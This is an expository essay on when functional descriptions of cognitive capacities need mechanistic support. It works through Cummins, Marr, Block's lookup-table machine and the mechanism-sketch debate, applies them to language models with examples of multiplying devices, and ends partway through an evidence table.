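# Checking functional descriptions of cognitive capacities against mechanisms

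## Functional and mechanistic descriptions of a cognitive capacity

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers describe cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, remembering and perceiving, in two broad ways. They describe a system functionally when they say what it does, regardless of what it is made of, and mechanistically when they identify its parts and explain how the parts' activities and connections produce the behaviour. They usually start with function because they can observe what a system does long before they can look inside it. Philosophers of psychology have long asked when a functional description needs support from a mechanism. The question has become a practical one for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

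Two devices can multiply one-digit numbers in different ways. Given 7 × 8, both return 56. One looks up the entry in row 7, column 8 of a table of a hundred products. The other starts at zero and adds 7 eight times. The two devices share a capacity, meaning something a system can do reliably under stated conditions. Here the capacity is to return the correct product whenever someone enters two digits and the power is on. The functional description "it multiplies digits" fits both devices and does not specify which process each one uses.

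"The device multiplies digits correctly" is a result claim, whose truth depends only on what the device achieves. "The device multiplies by repeated addition" is a process claim, because it is also about the steps or causal route that produce the result. It is true of one device and false of the other, although both always give the same answers. Everyday verbs tend to blur this distinction. Someone who says that a device "works out" 7 × 8 may mean only that it gives the answer, or may mean that it calculates the answer, which the device with the table does not do.

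### Cummins's functional analysis

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an influential account of how to explain a capacity. He argued against an older view, which he found in Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, that a thing's function explains why it is there. On that view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. But an artificial pump can circulate blood too, so from the fact that an animal's blood circulates, we can deduce only that the animal contains some kind of circulator. Similarly, if a box gives a run of correct products, we can infer that something in it multiplies, but not whether it contains a multiplication table.

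Cummins allowed some inferences from function to structure. He thought biologists were right to infer the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis, because the best explanation of photosynthesis, and the only one available, requires chlorophyll. Such an inference is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. It is weak for the multiplying box, because other mechanisms that multiply are easy to build.

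On Cummins's account, a part's function helps explain a capacity of the larger system. Sometimes a general law is enough to explain a capacity. For example, Archimedes' principle explains why a submerged cork rises, since the cork weighs less than the water it displaces. For complicated capacities, Cummins described functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones that amount to it when exercised in an organised way, meaning one that could be written as a program or flow chart. An assembly line, for instance, can turn out its product because each worker or machine can perform one task and the tasks follow a set order.

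The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. Cummins's other example is a person who knows nothing about cooking but bakes a cake by following a recipe. The whole cook does the stirring, so it would be a mistake to look for a component of the cook that stirs. A functional analysis may therefore list steps without assigning them to particular parts.

Cummins then defined a function by reference to such an analysis. Suppose that *A* is an analysis of system *s*'s capacity to do *ψ*. A part *x* has the function of doing *φ* in *s*, relative to *A*, if two conditions hold:

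- *x* is capable of doing *φ* in *s*;
- *A* accounts appropriately and adequately for *s*'s capacity to do *ψ*, in part by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do *φ*.

Suppose a device multiplies by adding repeatedly, and a small counter in it drops by one after each addition. The counter's function is to keep track of how many additions remain. The counter also gives off heat, but heat plays no part in any analysis of multiplication, so giving it off is not the counter's function relative to that capacity. Cummins used the same reasoning to explain why it sounds right to call the heart a pump and odd to call it a noise-maker.

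Some analyses are presumably true but explain very little. Cummins's example of a trivial analysis is that each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine, and changes in heart rate account for changes in the overall tempo. In his view, an analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, when they differ from it in type, and when their organisation contributes more to the explanation. Repeated addition does moderately well by these criteria, since adding is simpler than multiplying but closely related to it. A fuller analysis would also break addition into operations on single digits. The table is an odd case because fetching a stored entry is nothing like multiplying, yet the program has hardly any steps and whoever filled in the table had already done the arithmetic.

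A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. To describe the mechanism of the repeated-addition device, an engineer would have to identify the adder, the counter and the register that holds the running total, and show how signals pass between them. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, notes that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation share a lot, since both explain a system by what goes on in its parts. Mechanistic explanation also represents the objects involved, which functional analysis leaves out, and philosophers dispute whether this omission makes a functional analysis an unfinished description of a mechanism. Cummins compared functional analysis to an electronic schematic, where each symbol stands for any physical object that has a certain capacity, so an engineer can implement the same schematic with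 many different components.

### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), David Marr, who studied human and machine vision, offered another way to sort descriptions. He distinguished three levels at which one needs to understand any information-processing device, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

Marr called the top level of description the computational theory. It covers what a device does and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them, and Marr explained this by what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. The word "computational" can be misleading,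 because this level describes the problem the device solves and not the steps it takes to solve it.

The steps belong to the middle level, that of representation and algorithm. A representation is a system for making certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary, and each notation makes some tasks easy and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, as powers of two are in binary. So the choice of algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, often depends on the choice of representation. For example, writing a zero after a binary number doubles it, just as writing a zero after a decimal number multiplies it by ten. Since 7 is 111 in binary and 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, a binary device can find 7 × 8 by writing three zeros after 111, which gives 111000, or 56.

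The bottom level is the hardware that runs the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors. Marr also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, which played tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so a finding at one level may settle few questions at the others. He is known for proposing three levels, but an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), listed four. It separated the particular mechanisms that implement an algorithm from the hardware that realises those mechanisms.

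### How much a functional description claims

Functional analysis has no single place among Marr's levels, because an analysis can stop early or go on for a long time. A third device helps to show the range. It works in decimal and multiplies by doubling: to find 7 × 8 it adds 7 to itself to get 14, adds 14 to itself to get 28, and adds 28 to itself to get 56. That takes three additions where the repeated-addition device needs eight. (For 7 × 6 it would double twice and add the two results, 14 and 28.)

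| Claim about the device | Stored table | Repeated addition | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns the product of any two digits | True | True | True |
| It gets the product by adding | False | True | True |
| It adds the first number to a running total once for each unit of the second | False | True | False |

All three claims describe function, since none mentions a material or a location. The claim in the top row gives an input-output relation, which a user can check completely by entering all hundred pairs of digits. "It gets the product by adding" assigns the device a sub-capacity and says that this sub-capacity helps produce the answer. Finding an adder in the box would not establish this claim, because the device might use the adder for something else, such as numbering its receipts. The claim in the bottom row specifies an algorithm, so evidence for it would have to distinguish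 a device that passes through 7, 14 and 21 from one that passes through 7, 14 and 28.

The more a description says about a system's inner organisation, the more there is to check and the more could be false. The weakest description isn't therefore the best one, since "it multiplies digits" is easy to confirm but doesn't explain how the device multiplies them. Describing organisation rather than hardware also has the advantage that the same description can apply to physically different systems. Cummins observed that the more an explanation depends on organisation, the less special the physical facts are to the system in question. He found it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a certain problem in substantially the same way, but implausible that a synthesiser makes bell-like sounds in the same way as a bell, which has little organisation to share.

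### Manifest-function and sub-cognitive descriptions

Functional descriptions differ in vocabulary as well as in strength. People say that a program recognises faces, that a dog remembers where it buried a bone, or that a chatbot reasoned its way to an answer. These are manifest-function descriptions, which use everyday cognitive words and are based on what the whole system visibly accomplishes. The label is purely descriptive and isn't based on an established theory. A sub-cognitive description concerns what the parts do, below the level at which words such as "believes" or "infers" apply. For example, "This register adds its contents to the running total" is sub-cognitive, but it is still a functional description because the register could be made of silicon or brass.

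The word "subcognition" goes back at least to *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation* (1982), a technical report from Indiana University by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Copycat, a program he was then developing, illustrates the idea. As planned in *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), it would solve analogy puzzles about strings of letters, such as "if ABC changes to ABD, what should PQR change to?" It would do this with "codelets", small pieces of code that the system selects at random, with a higher chance for those it rates as more urgent. Hofstadter did not want a central reasoning engine that calls on an analogy-making engine when it needs one. One codelet might attach a link marking that Q follows P. Meanwhile, activation would spread through a network of linked concepts and change which codelets were likely to run next. No single codelet makes the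 analogy, which is a statistical outcome of many small operations. The statement "Copycat saw that the last letter should move up by one" and a log of its codelets would therefore describe the same episode in different vocabularies.

Robert French, who had worked with Hofstadter on such programs, brought the word "subcognitive" into the debate about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) used it for questions that reveal low-level, unconscious cognitive structure. He devised test questions to expose the network of overlapping associations that people build up over a lifetime. French concluded that the cognitive and subcognitive levels are inseparable, and that even a question that looks purely intellectual draws on associations the person answering is unaware of. He thought that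 any intelligence needs some subcognitive substrate, though not necessarily a human one.

If French is right, nobody can divide a mind into cognitive and subcognitive layers and test each separately. The contrast between manifest-function and sub-cognitive descriptions still holds, because these are two ways of describing a system, whether or not the system itself has two layers. French and Thomas (2015) made a related point about Marr, suggesting that if he were writing today, he might also have included how explicit conceptual structure emerges from lower levels. They added that this structure in turn affects those levels. If so, a log of small operations could be accurate line by line and still omit something that helps explain why those operations occurred.

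Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), between personal and sub-personal levels of explanation. If a woman touches a hot stove, "she pulled her hand away because it hurt" is a personal-level explanation, since it describes her as someone who feels and acts. Dennett thought the personal level could not explain how the pain moved her arm. That requires a sub-personal explanation, which describes her nerves and brain.

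Dennett's distinction between personal and sub-personal explanations concerns whom or what an explanation is about, while the distinction between manifest-function and sub-cognitive descriptions concerns vocabulary. A manifest-function description need not be about a person. It can apply to a dog, a program or anything else whose accomplishments an observer would report in cognitive words. Likewise, a sub-personal description need not be sub-cognitive. The sentence "the visual system infers the shape of a surface from its shading" is sub-personal because it concerns a part of someone, but it still uses the cognitive word "infers". To make it sub-cognitive, a scientist would have to replace "infers" with an account of which operations on brightness values yield which estimates of slope. A researcher who moves from a whole system to its parts but keeps the cognitive vocabulary ends up using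 the word that needed explaining in the explanation itself. Hofstadter and French were concerned with the unconscious activity beneath thought, but a sub-cognitive description in the wider sense need not assume any such activity and can apply to an adding machine as well as a brain.

### The working parts of a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns from text to predict how text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A program adds a likely token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment: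 the user's words, any material supplied with them, and what the model has written so far.

The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed mathematical function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the numerical strengths of the connections. Training adjusts them gradually to reduce the model's prediction error, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every input. In the multiplying devices, the entries of the stored table are roughly like weights, since they are in place before anyone asks a question. The running total is more like an activation.

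Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise it in successive layers based on the surrounding text. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the network has to connect "it" with "class". Each layer has several heads that work in parallel and can specialise in different relationships.

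A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Millière and Buckner present it as the neural-network counterpart of a mechanism, with the behaviour as the phenomenon to explain. Being active while a model answers "56" does not make an attention head part of the circuit for multiplication, because the head must also help cause the answer.

None of this vocabulary identifies the process a model uses for a particular capacity. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because training rewards next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all the model does. The training objective shaped the system but does not completely describe it. Developers also train chatbots after the prediction stage, on example conversations and human rankings of replies. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes a similar point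 in Marr's terms. Engineers know the network's training task and hardware, but the algorithms in between remain poorly characterised. Kelly treats next-token prediction as the computational-level description of the whole system, which is reasonable, but a single capacity needs its own description at that level. For "7 × 8 =", the relevant problem is multiplication. The model might solve it through an association that training fixed in the weights, or through something closer to arithmetic across several layers.

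A language model might do part of a task in its chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before its answer, such as "7 × 4 is 28, and twice 28 is 56". These tokens become part of the context, so they can affect the tokens that follow. They are still output, and the network computes a new set of activations to produce each one. Whether the activations behind the final "56" depend on the written steps is a separate process claim.

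## Deciding whether a claim depends on the process behind the behaviour

A checker can test whether a claim depends on the process by imagining two systems that would behave identically in every situation but work differently inside. If the claim could be true of only one of them, it depends on the process. For example, "it multiplies by adding" could be true of one system and false of the other. Claims about minds are harder to sort because people disagree about what the words mean. Someone who says that a chatbot reasoned its way to 56 may mean only that it wrote sensible steps and reached the right answer, but under some definitions it reasoned only if a valid process produced the answer.

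Knowing how a system works can also provide evidence for a claim that is not about its process. A user can check a multiplying device on every pair of single digits, but not on all 10⁴⁰ or so pairs of twenty-digit numbers. Anyone who expects the device to handle those numbers is assuming something about how it works. Finding that it contains a small stored table would undermine the expectation, while finding that it adds and carries would support it. The claim about twenty-digit numbers is still a result claim, because a device with a large enough table would also make it true. So two people who disagree about whether to look inside a system may disagree about what a claim means, or only about how much evidence it needs.

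### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. He used "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. Here, "intelligent" means having thought or reason, not the quality people compare when they call one person more intelligent than another.

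Block argued against a refined version of the Turing test. He thought human judges were unreliable, since they might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or accept a mindless one. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and responding with stock phrases, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and granted his opponents a definition of a "sensible" reply. On the resulting view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition" so that people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid would still count as intelligent.

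Block then described a machine that has this capacity. Its programmers begin with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words. The programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

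When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator responds with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up. If the programmers have done their job, the tape holds a sensible continuation for every remark the interrogator could make, so no question can expose the machine. Block also described a version that stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response, and the machine follows the matching branch.

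Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until people learn his method. Block thought that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even though programmers made it, just as people have their own intelligence even if they owe it to their parents' efforts.

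Block's argument excludes at least one kind of process but does not require any particular kind. He imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but whose minds work on different engineering principles, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He suggested that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which might have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admitted that he could not say much more, so his argument supports looking inside a system but gives only a vague idea of what to look for.

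One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One could add that the machine only types, so nothing connects its remarks about rain with getting wet or fetching an umbrella. Block had tried to rule out this objection by extending the example to a robot. If sense organs can deliver only finitely many distinguishable signals in a given time, programmers could in principle list every possible history of stimulation and store a suitable movement for each, so the robot would fetch the umbrella. Anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour would then have to find some other fault in what the robot does or accept that it is intelligent. Block's argument persuades only those who find the second option absurd.

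### The impossible size of the machine

Nobody could build Block's machine as he first described it. He considered an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe.

Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such an account. He added that the obstacle comes from physics, not psychology. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head while human psychology stayed the same. He also suggested ways to reduce the storage needed, such as storing a tree instead of separate strings, or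 limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English.

The reply works against a definition of intelligence, but has less force against someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. No complete table could exist in the actual universe, so a system that converses well for hours on unpredictable topics must be doing something else. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avert exponential explosion in search, where each added step multiplies the work. Block considered adding to the definition a condition that the system avoid this explosion, and argued that this concedes his point because it restricts how a system may produce its replies. He also found the condition ambiguous. If intelligent systems must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since they may only postpone it long enough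 to get by. If postponing it is enough, a compact version of his machine might also qualify.

Language models are not literally lookup tables. They don't store a list of conversations with a reply attached to each, and they can respond to prompts that nobody foresaw. They are also too small to hold a complete table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, but a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store information in, so it must use the same weights for a vast number of different contexts. Someone could in principle tabulate a model's output for every context it can accept, but that wouldn't make the model a lookup table, any more than it would the device that multiplies by repeated addition.

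Block noted that real people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine might match most of them with a relatively small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. A language model can similarly reproduce passages from its training data. It might recall the answer to one question and compute the answer to another, and we can't tell which it did in a particular case just by knowing that a complete table is impossible.

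### Starting from behaviour

Daniel Dennett defended the view that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for having beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program can rarely predict its moves from its wiring or code, but can often predict them by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail, a position philosophers call interpretationism.

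Dennett's best argument was that people who refuse to adopt the strategy miss something real. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. They might still fail to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Describing what the broker wants and believes captures this pattern. On Dennett's view, someone who attributes a belief to the broker is making a claim about the pattern and does not need to find a matching item in the broker's head.

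How much such a claim commits the speaker to depends on the account of belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deflating Deflationism* that a view as coarse-grained as Dennett's might count simple chatbots and chess computers as believers. At the other extreme, a theory could include the discomfort people typically feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and a system without that discomfort might then have no beliefs. Dennett's and Block's views also conflict on the lookup-table machine, since anyone who could predict Aunt Bertha's conversation by considering what she believes could predict the machine's in the same way. But interpretationism doesn't settle many claims about process. An observer using the strategy would expect "56" from all three multiplying devices, so even a committed interpretationist needs other evidence to tell which of them doubles.

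Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also begin with behaviour, but they describe their approach as evidential, not functionalist. They defend the thesis that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, and they leave consciousness aside. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and defend these as literally true. They think it is a mistake to start from computational details or an existing theory of mind. They then use "Holistic Network Assumptions", which are plausible links between mental capacities. For example, if answering implies knowledge, and knowledge implies belief, then a system that answers questions has beliefs. Another link is that action implies intention.

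The observations are hard to deny in their ordinary sense. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and the program replies "Lima", it would be odd to say it didn't answer. But people use "answer" broadly. The device with the stored table also answers when someone enters 7 × 8, yet few people would conclude that it knows any arithmetic.

The table also casts doubt on the inference from answering to knowing. People can answer by guessing, and Block mentioned a person who memorises responses in Chinese without understanding the language. The inference is usually reliable for humans because they usually answer from what they know, but whether it holds for a system with a different history and construction is part of the dispute. If "answers" means only that the program produced a fitting reply, a user can confirm that it answered by reading the screen, but this does not guarantee knowledge. If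 the word means more than that, the inference is stronger, but reading the screen is no longer enough to confirm that the program answered.

Cappelen and Dever could respond that their case rests on several kinds of behaviour. A system that answers, corrects itself, follows up on its suggestions and uses the information in a later task provides more evidence than a device that only returns products. This is a fair reply, and it explains why the stored table is a poor comparison for a chatbot. But these behaviours are not independent evidence, because the model could have learned them all from the same body of human text. Their argument gives some support to everyday attributions of knowledge and belief, but it does not identify the steps that led to a particular answer.

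Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious version of this approach. They regard everyday attributions as a reasonable default that further evidence can overturn. They accept this default for states that can be understood in metaphysically undemanding terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, but urge more caution about conscious experience. On their view, a checker can say that a system knows the capital of Peru without examining its mechanism, but should be willing to withdraw the claim on learning that the system works like Block's machine.

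### Functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms

Many claims in psychology divide a capacity into simpler ones, as in the functional analyses that Cummins described. In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that such an analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. In a blog post introducing the argument, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini wrote that psychological explanations describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe.

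If an analysis attributes capacities to a system, something in the system must exercise them. For example, a device that finds 7 × 8 by doubling must have parts that can add a number to itself and hold 14 and 28 along the way. Specifying those parts and their arrangement gives a mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver concluded from this that the original analysis was already an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

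Facts about parts can therefore refute a functional analysis. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, quotes Piccinini and Craver's definition of a "direct constraint". An analysis limits which parts and arrangements could be present, and the parts and their arrangement limit which functions the system could perform. An engineer who opened the multiplying device and found that nothing in it could hold an intermediate result would have refuted the doubling analysis, even if every product was correct. Piccinini and Craver also worried that if an analysis has no connection to components, its proposed sub-capacities might be no more than an arbitrary way of dividing up what the system does.

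Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, replies that a model can describe real causes without describing located parts. His main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that holds information in mind for a short time. One of its components, the "phonological loop", stores and rehearses the sounds of words. Psychologists draw the model as boxes and arrows, but the shapes of the boxes and the lengths of the arrows have no meaning, whereas the widths and positions in a diagram of a synapse represent real distances. Weiskopf also points to economics, where one can explain how a central bank affects lending without asking where the market is located. Piccinini and Craver allow parts to be scattered and diffuse, but Weiskopf thinks this risks making their thesis empty, since it would be unclear which complex systems were not mechanisms.

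Weiskopf uses the philosopher John Campbell's idea of a control variable to show that the components are more than arbitrary divisions. A control variable is a feature of a system that one can change systematically, with large and specific effects on the outcome. The phonological loop seems to fit. People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen" because the words in the first list sound alike, whereas similarity of meaning makes no difference. Their recall of a spoken list drops sharply if they have to keep repeating a word. Speech in an unfamiliar language disrupts their memory for digits shown on a screen, but white noise does not. According to the model, these effects occur because similar sounds cause confusion in the store, repeating a word occupies the rehearsal process, and irrelevant speech enters the store automatically. Psychologists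 can manipulate the loop in these ways without knowing where it is in the brain.

Calling a model a "sketch" implies that something is missing, and Weiskopf distinguishes two ways of adding detail. A psychologist can make the model more precise at its own level, for example by specifying the store's format. Someone can also explain how neurons implement the store, but this answers a new question, and the original explanation can stand without it, just as a stone can explain why a window broke without an account of where the stone came from. Weiskopf had already argued in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that non-mechanistic models of object recognition and categorisation can meet the standards for good explanations. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, Frances Egan similarly defends explanations that specify the mathematical function a system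 computes and show how computing it amounts to exercising the capacity in the system's normal environment.

The details an explanation needs may depend on the question. Rumana discusses an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of numbers and then indicated whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to respond when it was on the list as when it was not. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list each time, because people who stopped at a match would have been faster when there was one. Checking the whole list explains why the response times were equal rather than different, and facts about neurons would not improve that explanation. Rumana accepts that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for such comparative questions. She thinks it is more plausible when the aim is to explain everything about a single response, since the objects involved then make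 a difference too.

Rumana also argues that functional analysis may depend on something outside the mechanism, namely the task. In Sternberg's experiment, pulling a certain lever was correct because of his instructions and the numbers on the list. If the task exists independently of whatever performs it, an account of how people satisfy its conditions must describe both the task and the mechanism. Philosophers can dispute this view of tasks, but in practice an investigator who knew every part of a device would still need to know the task to judge whether the device had succeeded.

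Other critics have separated claims that are easily confused. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver use reasons about what functional analyses should be to support a claim about what they are. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three theses in their work: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. De Vivo accepts the first thesis, but argues that psychology can still explain on its own terms because it answers different questions.

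The replies most weaken the thesis that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory until someone identifies the parts. The working-memory model explains patterns of error that a map of neurons might not make clearer. But the replies don't undermine the claim that findings about parts can refute an analysis. Weiskopf accepts that evidence for or against a cognitive model can come from anywhere, including neuroscience, and says only that relying on such evidence doesn't make the explanation neuroscientific. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, a blog post on the same debate, leaves open how far psychological and neural models can diverge and how to reconcile them when they conflict.

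There would be strong evidence against a functional analysis if nothing in the system, however widely distributed, behaved as a proposed sub-capacity requires, or if something did behave that way but did not help produce the result. Failing to find one part for each box in the analysis would not be enough to refute it, because several parts may share a function and one part may serve several. Piccinini and Craver's example is the difference between beliefs and desires. A system could keep them in separate stores or in one store with a tag on each item, and a search for two stores would miss the second arrangement.

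### Low-level descriptions

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a description of the parts that a capacity is absent. People who say that a language model cannot reason because "it only predicts tokens" commit the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about. Cappelen and Dever call a similar move the "Just an X" fallacy. The description may be accurate, but the conclusion also needs the premise that nothing that predicts tokens can reason. *How Philosophers and Scientists View Cognitive AI* compares the inference to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. By the same logic, brains could not think because they are collections of firing neurons.

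Some descriptions of a process rule out a claim. "It only looks up stored products" is a good objection to "it multiplies by adding", because a device that takes its answer from a table doesn't get it by adding. "It only moves electric charges around" is a poor objection to the same claim, because it could be true of all three devices. Block's argument is similar to the first objection, since he described how his machine arrives at each reply. "It only predicts tokens" is closer to the second, because it describes the model's output and training but not how the model arrives at its predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) poses a more useful question: whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures sophisticated and specific enough to compare with human understanding. Answering that question requires evidence from inside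 particular models.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is meant to show that impressive behaviour is poor evidence for a mental capacity, usually because something else explains the behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two debunking strategies applied to language models and conclude that neither refutes every attribution of mentality to them.

When a model solves a problem but fails after a small detail changes, people become less confident that it has the relevant capacity. This argument from poor generalisation resembles a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect cheating or memorisation. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of inference but point out that a failure can have other explanations. For example, language models have struggled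 to count the r's in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its difficulty may be more like poor eyesight than poor counting.

Humans also fail in predictable ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. We don't conclude that they are incapable of checking a question. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly male. The models may have matched the question too quickly to a familiar answer, as people do with Moses. The comparison suggests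 that the models and the people went wrong by the same process, but it does not show this, because similar errors can have different causes.

These replies defend the claim that a model has some underlying ability, but not a claim that it is reliable. If a model miscounts letters whenever it receives ordinary text, it lacks the capacity to count letters under those conditions, whatever the reason. A developer deciding whether to trust its counts doesn't need to investigate further, but someone who wants to know whether the model can count at all should test it again with the letters separated.

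The other strategy appeals to a model's causal history, including its training and how it generates outputs. Some of these arguments aim to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that such an argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation.

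The claim that a model "was trained to predict text" often fails the competition condition. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model has to do a task that can be interpreted as arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a task in logic. Training on such examples might teach a model to reason or to use a shortcut, and the training objective alone does not determine which. It is also not obvious that describing a model as multiplying matrices competes with describing it as reasoning, just as a neurophysiological account of a person's behaviour does not have to compete with a psychological one.

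Even where two explanations compete, the simpler one is preferable only if they are otherwise equally good. Token prediction can explain any output after the fact, so it gives little idea of what a model will do next. Grzankowski and colleagues contrast it with the hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe, which predicts success on other tasks that require this ability. They are right that this hypothesis is more informative, although that does not make it true. A better rival would be equally specific, such as the hypothesis that the model has memorised the standard versions of a test of this ability. That predicts failure on unfamiliar versions, so an experimenter could test the two hypotheses against each other.

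The strategy is more convincing for reports of conscious experience. Training text contains many descriptions of what people feel, so a model could learn to produce similar ones whether or not it feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues consider this a plausible case of real competition.

Other arguments from history would, if sound, rule out the mental explanation altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Chatbots are further trained on conversations and human rankings, which weakens this factual premise, though it is debatable whether such training amounts to sharing thoughts. The argument also works only if understanding requires a certain kind of history. If a speaker uses "understanding" in a sense that includes this requirement, tests of present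 behaviour alone cannot establish that a model understands. Some everyday words plausibly do carry such a requirement. On causal theories of memory and perception, for example, a person remembers or perceives an event only if the event helped cause their present state in a suitable way.

### Evidence for different kinds of claim

A word such as "reasons" can express several kinds of claim, so a checker has to ask what would make the speaker withdraw the claim. The table shows what evidence each kind needs, using multiplication as the example.

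| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a task | The model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly | Correct answers on a fair sample of the task, under stated conditions |
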